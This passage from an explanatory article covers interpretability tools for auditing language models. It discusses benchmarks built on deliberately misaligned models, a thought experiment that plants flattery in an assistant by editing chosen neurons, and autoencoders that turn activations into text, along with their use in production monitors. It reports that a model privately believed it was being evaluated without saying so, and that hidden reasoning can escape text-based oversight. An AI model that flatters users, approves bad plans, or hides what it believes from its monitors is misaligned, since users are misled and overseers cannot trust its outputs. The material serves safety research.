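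Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a language model that researchers have intentionally misaligned. Agents that could read a text description of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the data that caused the misalignment. The researchers know what misalignment they introduced, so the test result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the model.

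In a similar test of judge-guided editing, researchers could plant two kinds of flattery in an assistant. They would train in gushing praise by changing only 20 chosen neurons, and calm approval of bad plans by changing another 20. A second team would then use a judge to choose which neurons to edit. If its list contained 18 of the first 20 neurons and none of the second 20, this would be direct evidence that the judge's blind spot for calm approval had affected which neurons were chosen. Human readers could confirm that the assistant still calmly approved bad plans after the edit.

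Success on a planted behaviour doesn't guarantee success on a natural one. Flattery that a model learns during ordinary training may involve far more components than flattery that researchers plant. Even in the planted case, the 20 trained neurons wouldn't be the whole cause, since they affect the output through parts of the model the researchers didn't change. A method that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a harder case, so the test is most useful for ruling methods out.

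### Reading activations as text

The tool those agents used, a natural language autoencoder, could also help check an edit. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

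For the business-plan assistant, a researcher could read the descriptions while the edited model comments on plans with fatal flaws. If the descriptions mention that the plan is hopeless and that the founder wants encouragement, but the comment is calm and approving, the edit has probably changed only the tone. A judge that reads only the comments could not detect this.

Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also checked their audit findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, notes that descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tool reads. It recommends checking even recurring themes independently.

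A tool trained on the original model's activations may describe an edited model's activations badly, especially if steering has made them unusual. At the edited layer, it may also describe the vector the researcher added instead of anything the model computed. Applying the tool to a later layer, and to a model with a random edit of the same size, would help separate these cases.

Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need for tools that translate activations into text because, Lindsey explains, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes bad behaviour harder to catch from their text. Such tools already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. For an edit, they are better at suggesting what human readers should look for than at determining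 whether it worked. Researchers should also keep them out of the search itself, because choosing the edit with the most innocent-looking descriptions would make the tool another evaluator guiding the edit.
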